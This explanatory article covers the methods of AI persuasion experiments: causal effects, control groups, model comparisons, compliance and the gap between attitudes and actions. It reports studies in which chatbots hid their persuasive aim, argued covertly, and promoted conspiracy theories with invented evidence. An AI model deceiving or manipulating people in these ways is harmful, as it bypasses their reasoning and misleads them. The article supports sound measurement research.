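# How the persuasive effects of AI vary between people, subjects and time spans, and how to measure the variation

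## What an AI persuasion experiment measures, and what it means for the effect to vary

AI persuasion means changing people's beliefs or behaviour through messages written by an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Most research on it concerns chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write replies to what a person types. A political campaign or a company could use such a chatbot to argue its case to millions of people at once, each in a separate conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found AI systems more persuasive than expert humans, including champion debaters. The effect may be smaller in ordinary use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that covert arguments over eight weeks moved opinions about a tenth as far as one openly persuasive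 conversation.

Both results are averages, so some people may have changed their views a lot and others not at all. A chatbot that changes minds about housing policy in one country may not change them on a medical question in another, and a clear change at the end of a conversation may be gone a month later.

### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

Influence is the broadest of the three terms. A chatbot that lists one restaurant above another may influence where someone eats, even though nobody intended it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats persuasion as influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. Rational persuasion uses facts and sound reasons, is open about its goal, and leaves the person free to weigh the case. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's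 capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a cognitive bias or misrepresenting information. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is a form of manipulation. Coercion is separate because it forcibly restricts a person's options.

These definitions depend on how a person is persuaded, so measuring opinions cannot show which kind of persuasion took place. Two people may both rise from 40 to 55 on a scale of support for a hospital reform, one because she learned an accurate figure about waiting times and the other because the chatbot made a figure up. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy, and they count manipulative cues in the conversation separately. They also distinguish harm from the process from harm from the outcome. They argue that the process of manipulation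 always does some harm, even when it fails, because it does not respect the person's ability to decide. Harm from the outcome depends on whether the person's belief or conduct changes, and on whether the change is bad for that person. The size of an effect on opinion is evidence only about harm from the outcome.

Researchers can measure three different outcomes after a conversation. Immediate agreement is how strongly a person endorses a statement a few minutes later. Satisfaction is whether the person enjoyed the exchange or felt understood. Lasting change is a difference in what the person believes or does weeks or months later. These outcomes can occur in any combination. A person may enjoy a conversation that changes nothing, agree with a chatbot they find irritating, or agree strongly at the end of the session and return to their old opinion within days.

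### One experiment from beginning to end

Researchers usually measure AI persuasion with survey experiments, in which they randomly assign each participant a message or conversation inside a questionnaire. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three such experiments, run between December 2024 and May 2025. The participants were 42,357 adults in the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Many took part more than once, so there were 76,977 responses. The experiments covered 707 political issues and 19 language models, from a very small one with half a billion adjustable parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most capable models in May 2025.

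A session began with a short writing task, which screened out people who typed nonsense. The participant then answered questions about age, education and politics, and read a statement on one randomly chosen issue. One such statement was that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050, even if food, fuel and housing became more expensive. The participant rated the policy on three scales from 0 to 100: how far they supported it, whether it was a bad idea (the researchers reversed this score), and whether it would have good consequences. The average of the three scores was the participant's starting attitude. The participant also explained the reasons for this attitude in a text box.

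Participants were then randomly assigned to groups. In the first experiment, each had a 75 per cent chance of having a political conversation with an AI model, a 5 per cent chance of reading a persuasive message of about 200 words, and a 20 per cent chance of being in the control group. Most of the control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics. In the two later experiments, the control topics included dogs, office work and printed books. Participants in the persuasion group were also randomly assigned a model, whether that model had information about them, and, in most cases, which of eight rhetorical strategies its instructions contained. One strategy was to use facts and evidence, and another was to tell personal stories.

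The model had instructions to win the participant's support for the assigned position, or strengthen that support if it already existed, without revealing that its goal was to persuade. Conversations could last up to ten turns. Participants could leave after two turns and still receive their full fixed payment, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes.

Afterwards, everyone answered the same three attitude questions again. They also explained in writing why their rating had or hadn't changed, and rated the conversation on enjoyment, learning, the strength of the arguments and whether they had felt understood. A debriefing explained the study's purpose. One month after the first experiment, the team questioned participants again. The design therefore measures agreement, satisfaction and lasting change separately, and a high score on one can't stand in for a high score on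 another.

The persuasive effect is the mean final rating in the persuasion group minus the mean final rating in the control group. Adjusting for starting attitudes makes the estimate more precise. The control group is needed because people's answers can shift without any persuasion. Writing out one's reasons may harden or soften an opinion, and few people give exactly the same number twice on a 100-point scale. Both groups write out their reasons and give two ratings, so subtracting one mean from the other removes the effect of those steps.

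Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 9.4 points across all the persuasive conversations. The smallest model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, moved ratings by 1.2 points, an estimate compatible with no effect. In the third experiment, Grok-3 moved ratings by 9.1 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5, and the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o by 8.6 and 11.8. A written message from GPT-4o moved ratings by about 6 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by almost 3 points more. The team also used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations with the most promising combination of AI model, training, instructions and personal information, and the average effect in those was 15.9 points.

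A result of 9.4 points means that the persuasion group finished, on average, 9.4 points higher on a 100-point scale than the control group. It does not mean that 9.4 per cent of participants changed sides, or that a typical participant moved by about 9 points.

### Two potential outcomes, one of them unseen

To see why, take one participant, Ben, whose issue is the emissions target. Y(1) is the rating Ben would give after the persuasive conversation, and Y(0) is the rating he would give after a chat about dogs. These are Ben's potential outcomes. The effect of the persuasive conversation on him is Y(1) − Y(0).

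The statistician Paul Holland gave a classic account of this way of defining effects in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), and credited the approach to Donald Rubin. He stressed that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. Ben's effect compares arguing about emissions with chatting about dogs, and it would be different if the alternative were reading a leaflet on climate policy.

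Ben has only one of the two conversations. If it is the persuasive one, Y(0) never occurs, so nobody can subtract it from Y(1). Nobody can observe both values for the same unit, and therefore nobody can observe the effect on that unit. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

Comparing Ben's rating before the conversation with his rating after it gives his effect only if a chat about dogs would have left his rating unchanged, which is an assumption about an outcome nobody saw. Giving Ben both conversations, with the chat about dogs first, does not help much either. Holland spelled out the two assumptions this requires: the response to the control condition must not depend on when it happens, and going through the control condition must not alter the later response to the treatment. These assumptions hold well enough for a light switch, but they are doubtful for a person,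 since Ben may grow tired or try to stay consistent with the rating he has just given. Reversing the order makes things worse, because Ben would already have heard the persuasive argument before the control conversation.

Researchers can, however, estimate an average. The average treatment effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over everyone in the study. With E standing for "the mean of", and because the mean of a difference equals the difference between the means,

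E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

The right-hand side no longer requires both outcomes from the same person. Participants in the persuasion group supply the first mean, and those in the control group supply the second. This works because random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups before the conversations begin.

The notation also assumes that there is no interference between units, as *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions* (2023) makes explicit. This means that Ben's rating does not depend on which conversation somebody else had. The assumption is reasonable for strangers filling in separate questionnaires, but less so when people talk with friends and family about what a chatbot told them.

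### One average, several patterns

Suppose a study has four participants and we could see both potential outcomes for each, which is impossible in practice. The table gives their ratings after the neutral chat, then two ways they might respond to the persuasive one.

| Participant | After the neutral chat | After persuasion, if everyone moves | After persuasion, if only Ben moves |
|---|---|---|---|
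| Ana | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Ben | 40 | 45 | 60 |
| Chloe | 60 | 65 | 60 |
| Dan | 80 | 85 | 80 |
| Mean | 50 | 55 | 55 |

The average treatment effect is 5 points whether each person moves by 5 or Ben moves by 20 and the others don't move. It would also be 5 if Ana and Ben rose by 15 points while Chloe and Dan reacted against the chatbot and fell by 5.

A real experiment would show only one rating per person. There are six ways to put two of the four people in the persuasion group and two in the control group. If only Ben moves, the difference between the groups ranges from −30 to +40 points, depending on the assignment. The mean over all six assignments is exactly 5, as it is for the other patterns. Experimenters need large samples to reduce this variation. With thousands of people, chance differences between the groups nearly cancel, and the estimate settles close to 5 whichever pattern is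 true. The spread of ratings can hint at whether the effect varies, because a shift of the same size for everybody would leave the spread unchanged, but it cannot show who moved.

To find out more, researchers sort participants by some characteristic X that they recorded before the conversation, and estimate the effect within each group. The result is the conditional average treatment effect:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

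τ(x) is the mean effect among people whose characteristic X has the value x. Let X be a person's initial position on the policy, with Ana and Ben as opponents and Chloe and Dan as supporters. If everyone moves by 5, the effect is 5 in both groups. If only Ben moves, it is 10 among the opponents and 0 among the supporters. In the case where some people react against the chatbot, it is 15 among the opponents and −5 among the supporters. The overall average is 5 in all three cases, but the group averages differ from case to case. In the last two cases, initial position is a moderator, a characteristic measured before treatment that the size of the effect varies with.

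Sorting people into groups still hides any variation within a group, because researchers can't observe individual effects and can only compare group averages. If only Ben's opinion changes, the opponents' effect of 10 is the average of 0 for Ana and 20 for Ben. Another characteristic might separate the two, but only if the researchers asked about it.

Statisticians call this variation effect heterogeneity, and it is easy to confuse with ordinary disagreement. Ana and Dan are 60 points apart in their opinions, but if everyone moves by 5 points, the effect on both of them is the same. A survey showing that older people support a policy more than younger people after talking to a chatbot would not show which group the chatbot had moved.

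The experiments in Science give a real example of a conditional effect. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an average effect of 9.4 points across all participants and 15.2 points among those who disagreed with the assigned position at the start. Part of the gap may come from the scale, since a person who starts at 95 can gain only 5 more points.

### Where effects can vary, and why it matters for risk

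Effects can differ between people, as in the four-person study. They can also differ by subject and country. A voter's opinion on rail investment may be easier or harder to shift than a saver's choice of pension fund, and either may be easier to shift in one country than in another. Effects can also differ over time, between the minute after a conversation and the following month, or between a single conversation and a year of daily ones. The 9.4 points are an average over hundreds of political issues, in one country, for paid participants who answered straight after one conversation.

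An average over any of these dimensions can hide what someone assessing risk most needs to know. Decisions such as votes are often yes or no. If a rating of 50 divides the two sides, the uniform 5-point shift in the table moves nobody to the other side, but the 20-point shift moves Ben. With other starting points, the uniform shift can change more people's sides. If all four people had started at 47, it would have moved all of them.

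The kind of harm matters too. Akbulut and colleagues point out that slight harm to each individual may add up to large harm to a society. A small shift that reaches nearly everybody before an election carries this danger. Where the subject is a person's savings or medical treatment, the danger may lie in the few people who move a long way, even if the average is low. An average near zero can also result from two large movements in opposite directions, which would leave a population more divided. The danger also depends on timing. An effect that fades within a week would hardly matter for a vote three months away, but it could decide one held the next morning.

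## What participants are assigned to and compared with

An effect is always relative to an alternative, so the choice of comparison group can change the reported number even when the AI behaves in exactly the same way. Suppose people rate a policy at 60 on average after an AI has argued for it, 50 after a chat about something else, 56 after reading a leaflet in favour, 57 after a human has argued for it, and 41 after an AI has argued against it. Researchers could correctly report the effect of the first conversation as 10 points relative to the unrelated chat, 4 relative to the leaflet, 3 relative to the human, or 19 relative to the AI arguing against the policy.

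### Four alternatives to a persuasive conversation

A chat with an AI about an unrelated subject takes time, involves typing and may affect how people feel about the AI, just as a persuasive conversation does. Subtracting the result for people who had an unrelated chat leaves the effect of the persuasive content. Some studies use a less closely matched comparison. In the two experiments in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), the comparison group watched a 30-second video unrelated to politics or, in some cases, saw a blank page. The estimates therefore include any effect that several minutes of chatting with an AI has on people's answers, whatever the subject. This extra effect is probably small. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier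 experiments in which people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated hardly changed their belief in a conspiracy theory.

Studies of written text can use an off-topic passage in the same way. In the persuasion experiment in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 7,996 readers each rated five political propositions before and after reading a paragraph. Two of the paragraphs were human writing, two were AI writing, and one was on an unrelated topic such as coral reefs or lighthouses. Comparing responses from the same reader removes differences between readers, but one paragraph may affect the response to the next, so the researchers randomised the order and never gave a reader two paragraphs on the same proposition.

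When the comparison group reads static information arguing for the same side, the difference between the groups estimates what the conversation adds. Using GPT-4.5, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation moved ratings 3.6 points further than a 200-word message did, or 52 per cent more. The gain may come partly from the AI's answers to each person's objections and partly from quantity, since a nine-minute conversation can include far more material than 200 words. Separating the two would require a written text as long and as full of facts as the conversation. Akbulut and colleagues also used static cards as their baseline, so their effects are relative to reading too.

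A human persuader is a good comparison for finding out what would change if AI took over a person's job, but the answer depends on which human is chosen. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared several kinds of human persuader with the same neutral chat. Randomly recruited online workers moved ratings by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters by 8.3. After about eight hours of coaching, debaters moved ratings by 9.7 points. The AI's lead was 8.2 points over the online workers and 4.1 over the coached debaters.

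The AI's advantage also depended on how much and how fast it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). This restricted comparison helps to explain where the advantage comes from, but the unrestricted one is the better guide to the effect of replacing canvassers with a chatbot, because a campaign would have no reason to slow the chatbot down.

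By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that spoken conversations with GPT-4o had 65 per cent of the effect of conversations with a human. The AI system, the medium and the human persuaders all differ from those in the 2026 experiments, so comparing the two results does not show how much the persuasiveness of AI alone has changed.

### Two opposing arguments measure a swing

Some experiments have no neutral group. The researchers assign one group to an AI that argues for a position and another to an AI that argues against it. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* in 2025, used this design in three elections, in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each participant talked to an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates, chosen at random.

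The difference between two such groups is a swing. With Y(for) and Y(against) as a person's ratings after the two conversations, and Y(0) as the rating after a neutral chat,

E[Y(for) − Y(against)] = E[Y(for) − Y(0)] + E[Y(0) − Y(against)].

The first term on the right is the movement that the supporting AI causes, and the second is the movement that the opposing AI causes. Half the swing is the average of the two, so it equals each movement if they are the same size but may not be close to either if they differ.

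In four experiments by Costello and colleagues, each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued either that it was true or that it was false. In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, a swing of 25.7 points. Most of the gap between this figure and the 9.4 points from the *Science* experiments comes from adding the rise and the fall together, so the two figures don't show that AI is nearly three times as persuasive about conspiracy theories as about British politics.

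The separate figures, a rise of 13.6 points and a fall of 12.1, are changes from before the conversation to after it, so they measure the AI's effects only if belief would not have changed anyway. Suppose that rating a theory a second time raises belief by 3 points whatever the AI says. The promoting AI would then have caused a rise of only 10.6 points, and the debunking AI a fall of 15.1. The difference between the groups would still be 25.7 points, because this drift affects both equally. Costello and colleagues conclude that promotion and debunking were about equally powerful on average. That conclusion assumes almost no drift, and their evidence for this assumption comes from earlier experiments.

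### Arguing against what a person already thinks

Researchers must also decide which side each participant will hear. In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues chose one side of each issue in advance, so some participants heard arguments for a position they already held. Every chatbot that discussed immigration argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents, and every one that discussed the minimum wage argued against raising the federal rate from $7.25 to $15 an hour.

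In the second experiment, the chatbot argued against whatever position the participant had stated beforehand. This meant that every participant had a view to be talked out of, but only opponents of a policy heard the case for it, and only supporters heard the case against. The effect of the argument's direction therefore can't be separated from differences between supporters and opponents.

The chatbots were more persuasive when they argued for the policies, both of which Democrats tend to favour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, raised the share of participants on its side by 26.2 percentage points when it argued in favour and by 11.8 when it argued against. Language models may be better at making liberal arguments, or the people who opposed these policies may have held their views less firmly than the people who supported them. Chen and colleagues note that their design cannot separate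 these explanations, and that their choice of issues or the kind of people who sign up for paid surveys could also explain the difference.

Grok 4, the only model in both experiments, had an average effect on immigration of 18.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 12.0 in the second. The second average was lower because only that experiment included arguments against the immigration policy. In that experiment, Grok 4 moved opponents towards the policy by 19.1 points and supporters away from it by 4.9, and the 12.0 is the average of these two effects.

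To compare fairly how well an AI argues for and against a belief, researchers can randomly assign its side among people who could move either way. Costello and colleagues kept only participants whose belief in their chosen theory lay between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale, then randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the theory. The two groups therefore contained the same kinds of people, but the results cover only the undecided, not committed believers or sceptics.

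### The AI system is part of the treatment

"A conversation with an AI" can refer to many different treatments. Chen and colleagues tested seven models from four companies, all among the most capable available in the second half of 2025, on 19,145 American participants, with 12,988 in the first experiment in August and 6,157 in the second in November. The researchers converted answers on a five-point agreement scale into yes or no, so an effect of 20 means that the share of people on the chatbot's side was 20 percentage points higher than in the comparison group. These effects cannot be compared with the 9.4 points, which measure average movement on a 100-point scale.

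| Treatment | Immigration | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| **August 2025, one fixed side per issue** | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Campaign advertisement | 13.5 | 5.9 |
| **November 2025, against the participant's view** | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5 | 15.8 | 14.5 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.2 | 13.6 |
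| Grok 4 | 12.0 | 10.7 |

All four models in the August experiment beat the advertisements, with average effects of 20.3 points on immigration and 13.6 on the minimum wage. But the advertisements were videos of less than a minute, while a typical conversation had seven turns and about 600 words from the chatbot. The result therefore does not show that the chatbot's arguments were better than those in the videos, though it is useful to a campaign deciding what to show a willing audience.

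The minimum-wage advertisement was also not tested in the August experiment, because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. The researchers moved those participants into the comparison group and used an estimate from one of their earlier studies instead. The advertisement had an effect of 9.7 points in that study, but the estimate fell to 5.9 after they reweighted the earlier participants to resemble the new ones in age, politics and other characteristics. The chatbots' average effect is larger than both estimates, but how much larger depends heavily on this adjustment.

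Claude came first on both issues in both experiments, and Grok came last in three of the four comparisons. This ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. In November, the average effect over both issues and both directions was 18.7 points for Claude (confidence interval 8.7 to 28.6) and 11.8 for Grok (5.9 to 17.8). The intervals are wide because each model's effect varied a lot between issues and directions. When the chatbots argued against the immigration policy, GPT-5 did slightly better than Claude.

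The models' ranking also depends on the prompt, the written instructions a model receives before the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an instruction to argue with facts and evidence raised the average effect by 27 per cent compared with a plain instruction to persuade. Chen and colleagues copied the factual prompt word for word and found no overall advantage on their yes-or-no measure. In November it appeared to raise Claude's effect from 17.4 points to 20.3 and Grok's from 10.4 to 13.7, but GPT-5 fell from 20.4, the highest of the four models with the plain prompt, to 11.0, the lowest with the factual one. On the full five-point scale, the factual prompt was slightly ahead on both issues in both experiments, so the outcome measure may explain part of the disagreement with the earlier study.

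Even a model's name does not identify the treatment. In the *Science* experiments, two versions of GPT-4o differed in persuasive effect by 3.5 points when compared directly. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this to post-training, the further training that shapes how a finished model behaves. The gap is about as large as the 3.2 points they estimated would come from training a model with a hundred times as much computing power.

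### When the AI does not do what the researchers assigned

In an AI persuasion experiment, the AI may not argue its assigned side, just as patients in a drug trial may not take their pills. Costello and colleagues encountered this problem in their fourth experiment, in which 1,272 participants each talked to one of four models. The prompt told the models to argue for or against a conspiracy theory and allowed them to invent evidence. An automated evaluator then judged from the first substantive reply whether the model had tried to persuade in the assigned direction. It agreed with human coders 84 per cent of the time.

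When assigned to promote the theory, Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 97 per cent of conversations, Grok 4 in 94 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro in 88 per cent. GPT-5.2 complied in only 21.4 per cent, argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent and openly refused in 15.6 per cent. Belief in the theory consequently fell among the people GPT-5.2 was supposed to convince.

The intent-to-treat effect is the effect of being assigned to a condition, whether or not the person received what it was meant to deliver. For GPT-5.2, it measures what happens in practice when somebody prompts the model to spread a conspiracy theory, whether or not the model complies. It does not show how persuasive the model would be if it complied. Keeping only the compliant conversations to estimate this can undo the randomisation, because compliance comes after assignment and may depend on the participant.

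Suppose half the participants believe a plausible theory and half believe a wild one. The AI moves the first half by 15 points in whichever direction it argues, and the second half by 5, so promotion and debunking each have an average effect of 10 points. If the AI refuses to promote wild theories but will debunk anything, the conversations in which it agrees to promote a theory involve only plausible ones and show an effect of 15 points, while the debunking conversations still average 10. Promotion then looks more effective than debunking only because the refusals removed people with wild theories from one of two randomly assigned groups.

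Costello and colleagues dealt with this in the fourth experiment by keeping every participant in the assigned group, following an intent-to-treat analysis they had registered in advance. For the first three experiments, they also worked out whether the model in each conversation would have complied if assigned the opposite side. They could then compare compliant promoting conversations with debunking conversations in which the model would have promoted the theory if asked. In the invented case, this comparison removes the wild theories from both groups and gives 15 points on each side.

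The correction mattered most in the third experiment, in which the prompt allowed the model to use only accurate arguments. GPT-4o complied in 85.2 per cent of promoting conversations and 99.5 per cent of debunking ones. In the matched comparison, promotion was 3.1 points weaker than debunking, with a confidence interval from 0.1 to 6.1. This is fairly weak evidence that the restriction favours debunking even when the model complies, because the interval barely excludes zero and the matching depends on an automated guess about a conversation that never took place. It is clearer that the restriction weakened promotion itself. The promoting effect fell by roughly two thirds across all conversations and by about a third among the compliant ones, so much of the reduction came from refusals.

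### What differences between studies can explain

A comparison of many studies might show how much effects depend on the model, the format and the subject. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) tried this in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, using seven studies from 2023 to 2025 with a total of 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers, corrected for small samples.

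The pooled difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations, which is not distinguishable from zero. The human persuaders may have been effective themselves, so this result does not show that AI failed to persuade anyone. The studies' results also differed, and about 76 per cent of the variation between them was more than chance would explain, according to a statistic called I².

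The model, the format and the subject together accounted for 82 per cent of this variation, though none of the three was statistically significant on its own. In the joint analysis, the persuasive effect was 0.49 larger for conversations than for single messages, and 0.22 larger for health than for politics.

Those figures are weak evidence. The joint analysis estimated five differences and a baseline from only 12 results, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be overfitted to chance features of these particular studies. The GPT-3 comparisons all used a single written message, the Claude comparisons all used a conversation, and only GPT-4 was tested in both formats. Even then, GPT-4's conversations were about politics and its messages were about health. The apparent advantage of conversation therefore depends on two GPT-4 studies, with two GPT-3 studies helping to adjust for subject.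 The analysis also ranks GPT-3 models above GPT-4, though it is hard to believe that they are really more persuasive. Nor does it account for the skill of the human persuaders, although the later experiment with debaters and canvassers found that the AI's lead could halve or double depending on which humans it was compared with.

A second meta-analysis found an advantage for AI where the first had found none. In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) had a team of AI agents search for studies, extract the results and pool them. The agents used eight studies, five of them from the earlier set, and produced a pooled estimate of 0.143 in favour of AI, with a confidence interval from 0.059 to 0.226. The question was broader than in the first analysis because it also allowed comparisons with control messages that no human persuader had written. One of the eight studies measured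 which messages people preferred, and the researchers judged its inclusion a mistake. Taherinezhad and colleagues regard the two estimates as broadly similar because they lie within 0.20 of each other, but that margin is larger than either estimate.

### What a study must record for later comparison

Pooling will work better when studies describe their treatments precisely. For the model, this means reporting the exact dated version, how the researchers accessed it, and whether they altered its safety settings or trained it further. Costello and colleagues give the full identifier of the GPT-4o version they used. They also disclose that Google upgraded Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro during their fourth experiment, so the "Gemini" result mixes two versions. Because models can change during an experiment, studies should also give the dates of data collection.

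Studies need to quote the prompt word for word, because readers can't tell from a label such as "persuasive" whether the model had to argue from facts, could invent them, had to conceal its aim, or received information about the participant. Studies also need to report the length and speed of the model's replies. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* shows that these can account for the whole gap in persuasiveness between an AI and a skilled human. It also shows that models followed instructions about length only loosely, so the actual length of the replies is more informative than the length requested in the prompt.

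Finally, a study should report how often the model complied in each condition and keep the transcripts for others to check. Chen and colleagues reported full compliance in their first experiment, but a technical fault had prevented them from recording the GPT-4.1 conversations, so nobody can check what that model said to participants.

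## Beliefs, stated intentions and actions as outcomes

The same conversations can appear to affect different people depending on what researchers ask afterwards. In the American experiment in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, the AI supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. It shifted the candidate preferences of the other side's supporters by about 2 to 4 points out of 100 and hardly changed those of its own side's supporters, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Likelihood of voting, however, rose by 2.6 points among Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Trump AI and by 2.4 points among Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Harris AI, while neither AI clearly changed how likely the other side's supporters were to vote.

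The researchers also asked participants whom they would vote for if the election were held that day. The pro-Harris AI raised the share choosing Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump AI raised the share choosing Trump by 1.4 points, with no detectable difference between supporters and opponents. The researchers suggest this happened because some opponents changed their preference and some supporters became more certain to vote.

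All three questions record what people say. The first measures an attitude, and the other two measure stated intentions. Actions, such as signing a petition or giving away money, are a third kind of outcome.

### Supporting a petition and signing it

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with British adults, run in September 2025 and March 2026. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Most participants then talked to an AI that tried to get them to sign, while about a fifth talked to one about a non-political topic such as recycling. The conversations averaged about five turns and seven minutes. Afterwards, participants could open the petition's website, enter their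 name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind it. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant completed every step. They also measured support for the petition on a seven-point scale before and after the conversation.

In the first experiment, with 8,000 participants, the persuasive conversations raised the petition signing rate by 12.8 percentage points. Participants also gave the organisation an average of 8 pence more from their study bonus. In a tedious task that earned money for the organisation, they clicked 2.3 more times out of a possible 100, but this effect was not statistically significant when the analysis excluded the petition on child poverty.

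In the second experiment, with 9,950 participants, signing rose by 19.7 points. This experiment used some different models and petitions, and its prompts were designed to produce action, so the larger figure does not measure six months of progress in AI.

These prompts used eight strategies. Seven told the AI to do one thing each:

- stir up empathy or outrage
- help the participant plan when and how to act
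- describe the participant as someone who acts on their values
- draw out a series of growing commitments
- have the participant imagine regretting inaction
- give facts about the issue
- give facts about what one person's action can achieve

The eighth prompt described all of these strategies and let the AI choose among them. It raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. Giving facts about the issue raised signing the least, by 16.2 points, although it was among the best strategies for raising support for the petition.

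Versions of the treatment that changed attitudes more did not consistently change behaviour more. The first experiment combined five models with three kinds of prompt to make 15 versions. Across these versions, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 would be none. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

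With so few versions to compare, these correlations are very uncertain. A standard approximation gives 95 per cent confidence intervals of roughly −0.5 to 0.5 for the first and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second. Chance errors in each version's estimated effects also tend to make a real correlation look weaker. Across the same 15 versions, how much participants felt they had learned had a correlation of 0.87 with the effect on their support, so an equally strong correlation between support and signing would probably have been visible, but a moderate one could easily have been missed.

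The results for factual prompts are stronger evidence because the groups compared were larger. In the first experiment, facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200. The effects on signing were almost the same, at 12 and 13 percentage points respectively.

Studies that record only attitudes are therefore a poor guide to which prompt would collect the most signatures. The advantage of factual prompts in the *Science* experiments, for example, may not carry over to action.

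Some conclusions hold for both attitudes and actions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI beat professional canvassers on both. Its effect on political attitudes was nearly twice theirs. When participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. The donation experiment used a different prompt and only one AI model, so the change of outcome may not be the only reason for the wider gap.

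The choice of outcome also affects who appears persuadable. In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who did not already support the petition, while the effects on behaviour were concentrated among those who did. This pattern could arise if people sign only once their support passes a certain threshold. Someone who moves from 2 to 3 on a seven-point scale has changed their attitude but still has no wish to sign, whereas a supporter at 6 may need only a reminder. A study that measured only attitudes would miss the effect on the supporter, although a campaign might gain more from reaching such supporters than from softening opponents' views.

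### Believing a conspiracy theory and posting about it

Belief and public expression also diverged in the four experiments that Costello and colleagues ran with 3,996 American adults. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, promoting a conspiracy theory raised belief about as much as debunking lowered it. The second experiment used the standard version and had a similar result. Promotion raised belief by 11.9 points and debunking lowered it by 12.9.

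Although the average changes were equal, 16 per cent of the debunking group in the first experiment moved at least 40 points towards the AI's side, compared with 7 per cent of the promoting group. Part of this gap may come from the scale, because only people who started at 60 or below could rise by 40 points, and only people who started at 40 or above could fall by 40. The average starting belief was 55, so more people probably had room for a large fall.

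The fourth experiment added a measure of what people would say in public. Costello and colleagues thought it unethical to encourage people to publish conspiracy theories, so they asked 1,272 participants to write an imaginary social media post before the conversation and another after it. Participants also rated how likely they would be to share each post. Five language models scored each post's stance without being shown what the AI had argued. The researchers counted participants as willing to share a post if they rated their likelihood of sharing it above 50.

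After the debunking conversations, the share of participants willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. Promotion had much less effect on willingness to post. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 raised belief by 23.2 and 20.9 points, but willingness to post in favour rose by only 8.8 and 8.5 points, and neither of these smaller increases was statistically significant. Across all conversations, debunking shifted posts 28 times as much as promotion did, but that ratio includes GPT-5.2, which usually refused to promote the theories. Among conversations in which the AI complied, the ratio was about three.

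Costello and colleagues suggest that people may be more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe, because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. In support of this, they found the same asymmetry among participants whose beliefs had not moved towards the AI's side.

The missing neutral group is a bigger problem for posts than it was for belief, because the earlier experiments with unrelated chats do not show what happens to posts. People may become more cautious when they write a second post, whatever the AI has said. If this caution by itself reduced willingness to support the theory by 7.5 points, debunking would have lowered willingness by about 16 points and promotion by Claude would have raised it by about 16. The asymmetry would then disappear, though the difference between the two groups would remain. The outcome is also a stated intention, although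 Costello and colleagues cite earlier research in which such intentions predicted real sharing.

### Ceilings and floors

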